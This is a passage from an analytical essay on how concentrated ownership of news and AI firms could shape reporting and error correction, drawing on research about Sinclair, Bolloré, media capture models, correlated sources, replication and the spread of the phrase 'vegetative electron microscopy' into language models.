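George doubts that repeated coverage of the same stories is worth protecting, because readers did not buy fewer newspapers when the number of owners in a market fell. But steady sales are weak evidence that nothing valuable was lost, because readers cannot easily tell when a second reporter would have caught a mistake in the first one's story.

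Unlike radio owners, AI firms have one reason to pay for a second account of the same subject. Radio stations sold audiences to advertisers, and a second station with the same songs mostly divided an audience the owner already had. AI firms buy reporting as an input. In Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025), Prince called it the "fuel" of their products. A second investigation of a town's water would not take users away from the first, and could make the AI's answers more reliable. A firm would pay for it if wrong answers cost enough in lost customers or lawsuits. That is plausible for medical or financial advice, where users may discover a mistake when it harms them, but much less so for answers about a council's budget. Google's payment scheme does not yet reward this kind of checking.

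## How owners and funders change what is said

Five AI firms could each send a reporter to the same council meeting and publish very different accounts, depending on what each firm wanted. Researchers can measure an owner's influence when a news outlet is sold, because the town and the audience stay the same.

### Three owners of local television

Three companies, Sinclair, Nexstar and Gray, control 40 percent of the American television stations that produce their own news, according to *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi, 2026). Most earlier research covered only Sinclair, whose controlling family is openly conservative. Sinclair also requires its stations to broadcast some centrally made segments.

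In September 2017 Sinclair bought 14 Bonten Media Group stations, ten of which had their own news programmes. Transcripts from 743 stations, divided into 7.4 million segments of two and a half minutes, show that after the sale the Bonten stations increased national politics' share of airtime by about three percentage points relative to competitors in the same markets. That is a quarter of the average share, and much of the increase replaced coverage of local politics.

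The stations' language also moved to the right, as measured by comparing their phrases with those Republicans and Democrats use in Congress. The shift was small by the standards of Congress but equal to about one standard deviation among local stations. If stations' slant follows a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a station from the middle to the right of about five in six others. In the three months after the sale, the news programmes lost viewers equal to about 2.5 percent of a typical audience, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

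Politics was probably not Sinclair's only motive. The Bonten stations increased their coverage of the scandals around Donald Trump about as much as their coverage of foreign policy, which a purely partisan owner would have had little reason to do. A segment on national politics costs the same to produce whether one station shows it or a hundred do, but a report on a city council is useful in only one city. An AI firm with customers worldwide would have the same reason to prefer subjects that interest people everywhere.

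Martin and colleagues tested whether other large owners behave like Sinclair. The three companies they studied bought stations at different times, so the researchers could compare each purchased station with others in its market. They used transcripts from 2013 to 2019 to count how often each newscast mentioned local places and local politicians.

| New owner | Mentions of local places | Mentions of local politicians | Advertising during local news | Audience |
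|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinclair | Down about 10% | Down | Up 6.3% | No detectable change |
| Nexstar | Up by a similar amount | Up | Up 3.9% | Perhaps slightly up |
| Gray | No significant change | No clear change | No clear change | No detectable change |

The changes in coverage of local politicians were large, at 20 to 40 percent of the average. The owners were similar in size, and Sinclair and Nexstar bought similar kinds of stations, so Martin and colleagues conclude that an owner's identity predicts changes in coverage better than its size. They suspect that coverage changed differently because some owners care more about politics than others. Sinclair's executives give mostly to Republicans, while Nexstar has no controlling family and its political action committee divides its donations evenly between the parties. That explanation is plausible, but three companies are too few to establish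 which features of an owner matter.

The number of AI firms is therefore a poor guide to what they would publish. One might spend a lot on local reporting while another of the same size cut it, and their customers might not react much to either choice. Martin and colleagues could rule out a fall of more than 2.7 percent in the ratings of stations that Sinclair bought, even though those stations covered their own areas less. People also watch local news for the weather and sport, and a new owner usually keeps the same presenters and branding, so many viewers may not notice the change. Someone who uses a chatbot mainly for work or recipes would have even less reason to leave if it stopped covering the local council.

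Viewers in general did not seem to know less about their representative in Congress after one of the three companies bought a local station. Television news does affect what people know. In parts of a congressional district where local stations cover the representative more, people are better able to say who the representative is and whether they approve. But a purchase changes only one of about four stations in a market, and American rules generally stop one owner from controlling two of the top four. Where Sinclair's stations had larger audiences, its arrival did seem to reduce political knowledge. Rival stations therefore probably limited the damage, but they would not do so for a person who got all their news from one AI service.

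### A French owner and his journalists

An owner has to work through reporters and editors, who have their own opinions. Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Bias in the Media*, measured how much those opinions affect coverage by following thousands of French television and radio journalists who changed employers between 2002 and 2020. Suppose a presenter gives left-wing guests 60 percent of the political airtime at one station and 40 percent after moving to another. If other presenters who make the same move change their guests in the same way, the stations are responsible for the difference. Presenters are responsible for their mix of guests if it stays the same when they move.

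Decisions by the outlets accounted for three-quarters of the differences in political coverage, while journalists' own preferences accounted for little. An AI firm could therefore publish only one viewpoint even if it hired reporters with every kind of opinion.

The study also covers the billionaire Vincent Bolloré's takeover of the Canal Plus television group. In 2015 he became the main shareholder of Vivendi, which then owned the group. An earlier version, *Hosting Media Bias* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2024), found that the takeover raised the radical right's share of political speaking time on his channels by 5.5 percentage points, compared with a share of 7.6 percent on other channels. The change was greatest on his news channel, CNews. The radical right's share of airtime there was 7.4 percent in 2013–14 and had risen by nearly 15 points by 2019–20, according to the 2022 version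 (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues).

Presenters who stayed after Bolloré's takeover changed whom they invited. When the researchers compared the same presenters on the same channels before and after the takeover, they found almost the same shift to the right as they had overall. Many other presenters left, and a presenter's chance of staying fell by 15 percentage points, from 51 percent. Those who worked on news programmes and interviewed political guests were the most likely to leave, while those who had already tended to invite the radical right were more likely to stay.

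Cagé and colleagues found from salary data that this compliance cost the new owner almost nothing. They attribute this to journalists' weak bargaining position in an industry in crisis. Most of the presenters who left do not appear on any other channel in the data, so leaving probably ended many broadcasting careers.

The first and third links in the forecast are therefore connected. As independent newsrooms close, a reporter who objects to an employer's wishes has fewer other places to work, and the employer has less need to compromise. Prince's remark that plenty of journalists are out of work was about how cheaply an AI firm could hire them, but the shortage of jobs may also make them easier to direct. A lawyer who writes training exercises for extra income can refuse an assignment more easily than a reporter with no other job.

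Collective resistance has also failed. In 2023, after acquiring the newspaper *Journal du Dimanche*, Bolloré imposed an editor who publicly supported the far-right politician Éric Zemmour. The staff went on strike for 40 days, and about 60 journalists then left, but the editor stayed. The International Press Institute, a press freedom group, points out that the journalists had no formal say in a change of editorial policy.

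French broadcasting law requires channels to represent a range of political views, but the regulator, Arcom, had monitored only politicians' speaking time. Researchers found a larger shift to the right on Bolloré's channels when they also counted activists and commentators. The University of Mannheim's *After Takeover, French TV Channels Broadcast 50% More Far-Right Opinions* describes these speakers' time as unmonitored. In February 2024 France's highest administrative court ruled that Arcom had to consider everyone who takes part in a programme, and told it to reconsider its decision not to act against CNews, according to the economists' network CEPR. A rule that made AI firms quote the main parties equally could have the same weakness, because a firm could still choose which experts to quote.

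### What it costs to silence the news

Bolloré's channels moved toward his views. An owner with no strong views may still suppress a story to please a government. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) uses a mathematical model to show why such suppression is easier when there are few outlets.

In the model, several outlets have proof that a politician is bad. The politician can offer each of them a private reward to keep quiet, such as a bribe or a regulation that helps another of the owner's businesses. If even one outlet publishes the proof, all the voters find out and the politician loses the next election. The politician therefore gains nothing by rewarding only some of the outlets.

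An outlet that publishes the story alone gains the whole audience for it, which is worth *a*. If there are five outlets and all of them publish, each earns a fifth of *a*. To suppress the story, however, the politician has to pay each outlet the full *a*, because once the other four have agreed to keep quiet, the fifth could publish alone.

Rewards can also cost the politician more than they are worth to the outlet, because laws or the risk of prosecution get in the way. If τ is the cost of giving an outlet a benefit worth one, *n* is the number of outlets, and staying in office is worth *r*, the politician silences them all when

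n × τ × a ≤ r

Suppose the exclusive story is worth 10 to an outlet, the politician gives up 2 for each unit of benefit an outlet receives, and staying in office is worth 110 to the politician. Silencing each outlet then requires the politician to give up 20. The politician will silence five outlets for a total of 100, but with six the total would be 120, more than staying in office is worth, so the story comes out.

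Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief under President Alberto Fujimori, kept detailed records of his bribes. Besley and Prat cite research showing that he paid media owners about a hundred times as much as judges and politicians, which suggests that he considered the media the greatest threat. Other governments can reward owners less crudely, through policy. Until 2003, Fiat's group controlled two of Italy's three biggest national newspapers, and as a carmaker it stood to gain from limits on Asian car imports and from new roads.

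Data from 88 countries fit the model. Where the five biggest newspapers had more than 75 percent of the market, heads of government had been in office for an average of 10.8 years, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere. Corruption scores were also higher, at 3.5 compared with 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 6. The data don't establish cause, because authoritarian governments may cause both concentration and long terms in office, for example by closing newspapers that oppose them.

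The simple model assumes that every outlet finds the proof. In a more realistic version, outlets spend different amounts on reporting, and some scandals are harder to uncover. If a scandal is easy to find, many outlets know about it and the politician can't afford to silence them all. If uncovering it takes a year of work, only the few best newsrooms will know, and the politician needs to pay only them. A country with hundreds of newsletters might therefore still lose its most important investigations if only five AI firms could afford to carry them out.

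The model also assumes that one honest outlet informs everyone. That would be less true if each person relied on a single AI service, as Prince expects. Suppose five services each have a fifth of the voters and nobody switches. A politician who silences three of them keeps the story from 60 percent of voters, which may be enough to win. The services would also be cheap to silence, because a firm that published the story would gain no new users. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, Prat has since proposed judging media mergers by "attention share", which depends on how each person divides their attention among owners. The measure is meant to work across different kinds of media. It would distinguish a country where everyone consults five services from one where each person consults only one, even if the services' market shares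 were the same in both.

### Government pressure on AI firms

The American government has already used its power as a customer to influence what models say. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be neutral and nonpartisan. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

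The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies that December. They are milder than the order's title suggests. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compared them to how the government would treat any high-risk contract, and noted that the word "woke" appears only where the instructions cite the order. The order covers only what the government buys, but a firm that sells much the same model to everyone may find it easier to change it for all customers than to keep a separate government version.

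The US government put much harsher pressure on Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon, although the dispute was about how the military could use AI, not what models tell the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow unrestricted military use of the company's models because he was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In February 2026 Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products.

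In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government. She wrote that officials had wanted to "make a public example" of the company (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The following month, in a separate case about a different rule, a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The courts have given AI firms some protection from retaliation, but how much remains uncertain.

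Besley and Prat's model depends on competition for an audience, in which an outlet that refuses a bribe gains readers from those that accept. In competition for government contracts, a supplier that refuses can lose business to one that accepts. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Adding suppliers may therefore make each less willing to refuse.

AI firms may also be cheaper to silence than newspapers because news is a small part of what they sell. An exclusive story might sell many newspapers, but few people would switch AI services at work because of it. In the earlier example, suppose an exclusive is worth 1 to an AI firm instead of 10.

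| | Value of an exclusive story to one outlet | Cost of silencing five outlets | Outlets needed for the story to come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 10 | 100 | 6 |
| AI firms that mainly sell other services | 1 | 10 | 56 |

This calculation leaves τ at 2, but τ might be lower for AI firms, since a government can help or harm them through contracts, export rules and permits for data centres. Besley and Prat make the same point about any news outlet whose owner has other business interests. But customers who discovered that their AI service had hidden a scandal might stop trusting it on everything else. A firm that expected this could demand far more than the value of one story to stay silent.

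### Influence without instructions

A funder can also change what a whole field believes without asking anyone to change or suppress anything. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. An irregular heartbeat comes before most heart attacks, and the drugs made heartbeats more regular, so doctors prescribed them widely to prevent heart attacks. In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. They may have killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

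Researchers had disagreed from the start about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown and other cardiologists around Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years and cost a lot. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts.

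Morganroth used the same methods before and after he received company money, so the money did not corrupt him. But the money let researchers who used the short tests publish more, and they went on to write textbooks and advise the American drug regulator. Their method gradually became standard, even among researchers the companies did not fund.

Holman and Bruner built a simulation to check whether this could happen if money didn't bias anyone. In it, 20 researchers choose between giving patients a drug and giving them nothing. The drug succeeds 45 percent of the time, and doing nothing succeeds 50 percent of the time. But researchers define success differently, so some methods make the drug look better than it is. They all share their results and update their beliefs correctly from what they see.

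A company then pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method makes the drug appear to succeed at least three percentage points more often than it really does. The extra results influence all the researchers. Researchers occasionally leave, and each newcomer learns a method from an existing researcher, most often one who runs many trials. Company funding made the group less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding made this less likely still. Funding had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company could not favor one method over another.

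The same thing could happen in journalism. Suppose 100 reporters cover data centres. Half use figures the companies provide, and half collect their own from water and electricity suppliers. Each writes ten articles a year. An AI firm admires the first group's work and pays for research assistants, so each reporter in that group now writes 20 articles a year. Every year a fifth of all the reporters leave, and newcomers copy the methods behind the articles they read. The firm also pays for assistants for any newcomer who uses company figures.

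| | Reporters who use company figures | Share of articles based on company figures |
|---|---|---|
| Before the funding | 50 | 50% |
| First year of funding | 50 | 67% |
| After ten years | 78 | 87% |

No reporter in this example has changed their mind or received an instruction. A model trained on the articles from the tenth year would be learning from a set in which seven out of every eight contain company figures.

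Money from an independent funder can make a company's influence worse. Holman and Bruner added to their simulation a public agency that funded the most productive researchers. Some of them were productive only because of company money, so the agency supported the company's favourites. The researchers as a group did significantly better when the agency ignored any work the company had paid for. A charitable foundation that gave grants to the reporters with the most published articles could make the same mistake.

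The French data suggest that selection and pressure can work together, since Bolloré's takeover led existing presenters to change their guests and made those who already suited him more likely to stay. Payments can influence writers even when the funder doesn't choose who writes. For example, some publishers use Google's payment pilot to learn what content is valuable to its AI.

Researchers studying the effects of AI face a choice of methods much like the one in cardiology. Asking people how they feel after a week with a chatbot is quicker and cheaper than following them for five years. An AI firm could fund the short studies in good faith, because they produce results before the next model replaces the one they tested. If harm usually took years to appear, most published studies would then be too short to detect it.

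The company in Holman and Bruner's simulation knows from the start how favourable each researcher's method is, whereas a real funder would have to learn this from results and would sometimes choose badly. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that someone pays for a decisive test, which is how doctors eventually learned that the heart drugs were dangerous.

### What might protect reporters and researchers

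Many news organisations separate their owners from their editors, and an AI firm could do the same. Besley and Prat expect governments to influence state-owned media most easily, except for organisations such as the BBC, whose governance gives them some independence. The case of the *Journal du Dimanche* suggests that an effective separation would have to cover the appointment of editors, because an owner that can choose the editor can get the articles it wants without changing any. Winkle's cancelled contracts show that control of the budget matters too. A rule against interfering with articles would not prevent the selection effect, which occurs without any interference.

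Funders sometimes support work that harms their interests. Many researchers with drug company money played leading roles in the trial that exposed the heart drugs. Company money can also bring new ideas into a field. Industry involvement seems to have encouraged academic scientists to make more novel discoveries in research on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small flowering plant widely used in genetics. Stations also covered local politicians more after Nexstar bought them. A few AI firms might likewise be better employers than the struggling newspapers they replaced.

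Owners with opposing views offer another protection. Besley and Prat report that an earlier version of their model included outlets with political commitments, and that polarised outlets can be more expensive to silence, as long as voters are willing to switch between them. In the newspaper example, silencing five outlets cost 100 and staying in office was worth 110. Suppose one of the five owners dislikes the government, and exposing it is worth an extra 10 to that owner. Silencing that outlet now costs 40 instead of 20. This raises the total to 120, as a sixth outlet would, so silencing them all costs more than staying in office is worth.

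A conservative AI firm and a liberal one could therefore be harder for a government to control than two firms with no politics. Prince also expects Chinese and Indian AI firms. Besley and Prat suggest that foreign owners may depend less on a country's government, so an Indian firm might publish a story about the US government that American firms had suppressed, though it could face similar pressure over a story about the Indian government.

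But adding outlets can also increase bias. Besley and Prat cite models in which this happens because readers prefer news that confirms what they already believe or because reporters have political views of their own. With five opinionated AI firms, a scandal might be almost impossible to hide, but each firm might give its own customers a slanted account of it, and readers who use only one service would see only that account.

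If five rival AI firms each had a newsroom, each firm would have a commercial reason to investigate the other four and expose their mistakes. The firms would be much less eager to investigate practices they had in common. A reporter at one of them who wanted to look into tax breaks that all five received for their data centres would probably not be able to publish the story there.

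## How mistakes are caught when few sources are independent

The fourth link in the forecast is that people catch fewer mistakes because fewer of them have independently investigated the same question. The harm depends on how many sources remain and how often they are wrong about the same things.

### What a second account adds

Suppose a town's water is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a reporter who is right about such questions 90 percent of the time investigates and writes that it is safe. There is a 10 percent chance that she is wrong. A second, equally reliable reporter then does her own tests and reaches the same conclusion. Two such reporters are both right 81 percent of the time and both wrong 1 percent of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 1 in 82, or about 1.2 percent. The second article reduces the chance of error by almost nine-tenths, even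 if it contains no new facts.

If the second reporter had copied the first, the chance of error would still be 10 percent. Many real cases fall in between, because reporters who work separately may use the same laboratory or trust the same official. The correlation between their errors ranges from 0, if their mistakes are unrelated, to 1, if they are always wrong together. If the correlation is 0.3 and the two reporters agree, there is a 4.2 percent chance that they are wrong.

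A second account is most useful when the first is wrong. An independent reporter would then contradict the first account nine times in ten, so readers would know that someone had to check the facts again.

### The effective number of sources

Suppose that *n* sources each estimate how much lead is in the water. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two sources have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *r*σ², divided by *n*². This simplifies to

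variance of the average = rσ² + (1 − r)σ² ÷ n

Adding sources reduces the second term, which is the error specific to each source, but doesn't change the first, which is the error they share. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes this shared error as a constant penalty that a group incurs for correlation.

With independent sources, the variance of the average would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent sources that would be as accurate as the *n* correlated ones:

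effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Actual sources | Effective number, r = 0 | Effective number, r = 0.1 | Effective number, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Upper limit | None | 10 | 3.3 |

Sources with correlated errors are worth at most 1/*r* independent ones, where *r* is the correlation, because with enough sources only the shared error, *r*σ², remains. *Odds Law* (2026) applies the formula to committees and notes that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members are worth about ten independent voters. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such limits "remarkably low". According to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), a majority vote among AI agents with correlated errors also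 keeps some chance of being wrong, however many agents vote.

The formula makes a market with only five newsrooms look somewhat less worrying. If 100 outlets already have a correlation of 0.3, replacing them with five equally correlated ones reduces the effective number only from 3.3 to 2.3. Five newsrooms with a correlation of 0.1 would be slightly better than the original 100.

But the formula is about averaging, and reporters often correct a mistake when one of them finds evidence the others missed. One person who finds lead at a kitchen tap can disprove 99 articles that relied on samples from the treatment works. If each outlet independently has a 5 percent chance of thinking to test a tap, the chance that at least one does is 99.4 percent with 100 outlets but only 23 percent with five. Losing outlets may therefore do little harm to the average account and still make it much less likely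 that anyone finds such evidence.

### Many outlets, one article

French news outlets were already copying one another heavily in 2013. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2019), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, collected everything that outlets published online that year, including newspapers, broadcasters, websites and a news agency. They used a computer program to group the articles by event and trace who had published what first. Other outlets reproduced a quarter of the stories in under four minutes, which left little time to check them. According to a conference version of the study, only 33 percent of the content was original, and outlets hardly ever named the one they had copied.

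Original text is an imperfect sign of independent work. An editor may confirm an agency's story and still print the agency's words, while two reporters can describe the same press release in different words. The study measured how much French outlets copied, so it can't be used to estimate how often they checked the stories they printed.

Copies make up a smaller share of what people read than of what is published. In the 2017 version, original material was 32.6 percent of the content but an estimated 57.8 percent of what people read, based on audience figures and Facebook shares. Readers seem to favour outlets that do their own reporting, which gives those outlets some reward for it. A crawler that collects every page once would gather copies in proportion to how many are published, regardless of how many people read them. AI developers commonly delete duplicate pages before training, but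 a rewritten copy is harder to recognise than an exact one.

### Centralised research and replication

Medical research offers a way to test whether independent sources are more often right. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) checked 51,292 published claims that a particular drug makes a particular human gene more or less active. They compared these with a large series of automated laboratory experiments, whose results no journal had selected. They counted a claim as replicated if the gene's activity changed in the published direction. With only two possible directions, about half the claims would have replicated by chance.

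The main comparisons used the drug effects that were consistent across laboratory conditions. Claims that mostly rested on a single paper replicated 19 percent more often than chance. Those with about two supporting papers did no better, at 16 percent. The figure rose to 35 percent for claims with about three papers and 46 percent for those with about seven.

Some of this improvement probably comes from selection, because true claims are easier to confirm and so researchers publish more papers on them. The first paper on a claim was right 72 percent of the time when the claim later gained strong support, compared with 60 percent for claims with weak support.

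Danchev and colleagues then examined 2,493 claims, each reported in several papers. They called a community centralised if a few scientists had written a large share of the papers on a claim. The odds of replication were 64 percent lower in the most centralised communities than in the least centralised. A claim with wide support from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as one reported in a single paper. This roughly matches the formula's prediction for sources with highly correlated errors.

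Papers with shared authors agreed with each other 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for papers by separate teams. Anyone who judged the evidence by how much the papers agreed would have put more trust in the communities whose claims replicated less often.

The study can't prove that centralisation caused the failures. Close-knit groups may choose harder questions, and the automated experiments contain errors of their own. But claims also replicated more often when the teams had used different methods or built on different earlier papers, so the pattern holds for more than one measure of independence. Most claims (89 percent) had only one supporting paper, so there was no second paper to compare it with.

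### Settling too early on a wrong answer

People who investigate separately can still lose much of their independence if they see one another's conclusions too soon. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, illustrates this with a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns privately drawing a few and announcing which colour they think is more common. The fourth person draws two blue and one red, but the three people before her have all said red, so she sensibly says red as well. The third person would have said red whatever he drew, so his announcement added almost nothing to what she knew. Everyone after her reasons the same way, and a long run of matching verdicts rests on what the first one or two people drew.

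Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*. Three people answer a yes-or-no question in turn. Each has private evidence that is right 90 percent of the time, and anyone who is undecided says no. If the second person can't see the first one's answer, the third can in effect combine all three pieces of evidence and is right 97.2 percent of the time. If the second person can see it, she sometimes follows it against her own evidence, and the third person's accuracy falls to 93.6 percent.

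Noguchi and colleagues also show that openness works better when a few people have very strong evidence. One of them may contradict a long run of matching answers, and everyone who comes later can infer that this person probably had a good reason. Working separately is therefore most useful when each piece of evidence is fairly good but none is decisive.

A further problem for researchers is that their beliefs determine what they study next. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007), four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Only the two who favour the new treatment test it. It is better, but by bad luck both tests count slightly against it. When all four share the results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate drops to 46 percent, so nobody tests the treatment again and the mistake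 becomes permanent. If she had seen only her own result, her estimate would still have been 56 percent and she would have run another test.

Zollman simulated groups of researchers trying to find the better of two treatments. The researchers shared results either with everyone or only with their two neighbors in a ring. Groups in a ring found the better treatment more often, because a run of bad luck misled only a few people at a time, but fully connected groups were much faster. Zollman found the same trade-off between accuracy and speed when he tried every possible network of up to six people.

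The ring's advantage can shrink or disappear when conditions change. Zollman had made the treatments almost equally good, with success rates of 50 and 50.1 percent. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports results from the same simulation under many other conditions. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the difference in accuracy between the ring and the fully connected group was under two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and it vanished at 52.5 percent. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.12 percent of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The ring was always right but took 1,977 rounds, a very long delay for a gain of less than one percentage point.

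Rosenstock and colleagues found that restricting communication helps only when there are few researchers, each round produces little data and the options differ little. Even then, they think there are better remedies, such as requiring more evidence before anyone drops a theory, or having some stubborn people who keep testing it. They also cite a model in which some participants only want to win others over to their view, and in that model well-connected groups do better. This matters if a funder is pushing a conclusion, because isolated researchers would have less outside evidence against it.

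*Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) similarly concludes that cutting connections is only one of several ways to avoid settling too early, and that greater accuracy often takes a lot of resources. In 2025, Zollman himself held that no simple rule determines whether more connections are good or bad. He still thinks that a variety of approaches helps with difficult problems, and several laboratory experiments support this view.

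Five newsrooms would be a small group, which is one condition for the problem. Whether the other conditions held would depend on the story. A test for lead gives a clear answer, so a reporter who ran one could read a rival's article without harm. Whether a new teaching method helps a town's schools is a question much more like Zollman's example. If the first newsroom wrongly found no benefit in a small sample and the other four dropped the question, the error could last for years.

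### The history of "vegetative electron microscopy"

Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to photograph very small things. There is no technique called "vegetative electron microscopy", but the phrase has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers.

*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. When the papers were digitised, the software read straight across two columns of text and joined "vegetative" to "electron microscopy". The phrase then appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a separate translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

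Reviewers and editors at several journals let the phrase through. A Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym Paralabrax clathratus caught it and posted a comment in November 2022 on PubPeer, a site where readers discuss published papers. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that the chemist also told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who investigates research fraud in his spare time. Magazinov searched for other examples and suggested that the phrase came from a badly scanned page. A program that searches 130 million articles a week for signs of fake research now also looks for the phrase.

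Publishers were slow to correct the papers. In 2024, Springer Nature retracted the one the chemist had found, after an investigation that raised several other concerns about it. Another publisher, MDPI, changed "vegetative" to "scanning" in one of its papers. Elsevier at first defended the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", then later issued a correction. As of April 2025, Google Scholar still listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

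By then language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". When Snoswell and colleagues gave several models fragments of the original papers to complete, OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, consistently wrote the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The models most likely picked it up from Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages, which would explain why two rival companies' models made the same mistake.

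Snoswell and colleagues think that removing such errors may be almost impossible. Common Crawl holds millions of gigabytes of text, and most developers keep their training data secret. A filter that deleted every page with the phrase would also delete the articles that explain why it is wrong. However, developers can correct an error without deleting it, and newer models have probably been trained on some of those explanations. Snoswell and colleagues tested none of the models current in late 2026. They also used text fragments likely to prompt the mistake, so their test doesn't show how often a chatbot would make it in an ordinary answer.

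This error was unusually easy to catch because it was a strange phrase that a chemist could recognise at sight and anyone could search for. A wrong dose or date is harder to spot because it looks like any other number. The papers were also public, unlike the training exercises that AI firms buy. Even a public correction tends to spread less widely than the mistake. Zollman describes a model in which this happens because people pass on a correction only if they had already heard the error.

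### What machines can check

When machines can check a claim directly, the number of people who have looked into it matters much less. This is the best reason to think that a world with few independent sources could still be accurate, and it became much stronger in 2026. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It is unlikely to share the author's blind spots, and the author's reputation doesn't affect the result. One such check can catch an error that dozens of human readers miss because they all find the same wrong step plausible.

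People still have to check that a computer has proved what they think it has. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. One result was that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is a real guarantee, but it doesn't mean that the library is secure, and a proof checker can't catch a reader's mistake in thinking so. Proof checkers also can't determine who deserves credit. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which its proof rests.

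Measurement can check some scientific claims, much as proof checkers check mathematics. Danchev and colleagues used automated experiments to test tens of thousands of claims that no second laboratory had confirmed. The results were less clear-cut than a proof, since only 41 percent of the drug effects were consistent across different cells, doses and durations. Forecasts are easier to score, because a prediction about Friday's rain can be checked by Saturday. An AI firm can use checks like these to correct its models without paying for a second opinion.

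An AI firm may also check its answers for fear of losing customers. Suppose 10,000 subscribers rely on an AI firm's report that their water is safe, and the report has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If they discover an error, a tenth of them will cancel, and the firm will lose $100 for each, or $100,000 in total. If subscribers always discover an error, a second investigation that catches nine errors in ten would save the firm $9,000 on average, so it would be worth paying $5,000 for one. But if they discover only a fifth of such errors, the average saving is $1,800 and the firm will not pay.

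Customers usually learn of a mistake in an AI firm's report from someone else who has investigated. When independent newsrooms close, fewer errors become public, so the firm has less to lose by leaving its reports unchecked.

Local events often leave no evidence that an AI can check. An AI can read ten years of council minutes in seconds and may notice that two entries conflict. But the minutes are the council's own account, and if councillors made a deal outside the meeting, only someone who was there or who persuaded a witness to talk can report it. Sensors and video will fill some of these gaps, for example by measuring the lead in a pipe's water, if someone installs them and publishes the data.

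Historians rely on surviving evidence because they can't repeat past events. They can test a document's age or compare it with others, and AI may help them read archives that nobody has had time to study. But if only one side of a dispute left letters, AI can't recover what the other side would have written. Later historians will rely partly on today's local reporting, so an event that nobody covers now may be impossible to check in fifty years.

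Some disagreements remain after everyone accepts the facts. Once a town knows how much lead is in its water, residents still have to decide whether to replace the pipes at once and pay much higher bills, or replace them over 20 years and accept some risk to children in the meantime. They can't look up the right answer. Comparing arguments from people who weigh the cost and the risk differently can help them decide, but only if more than one of those people has somewhere to publish.

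## How alike model answers are, and how much their sources explain

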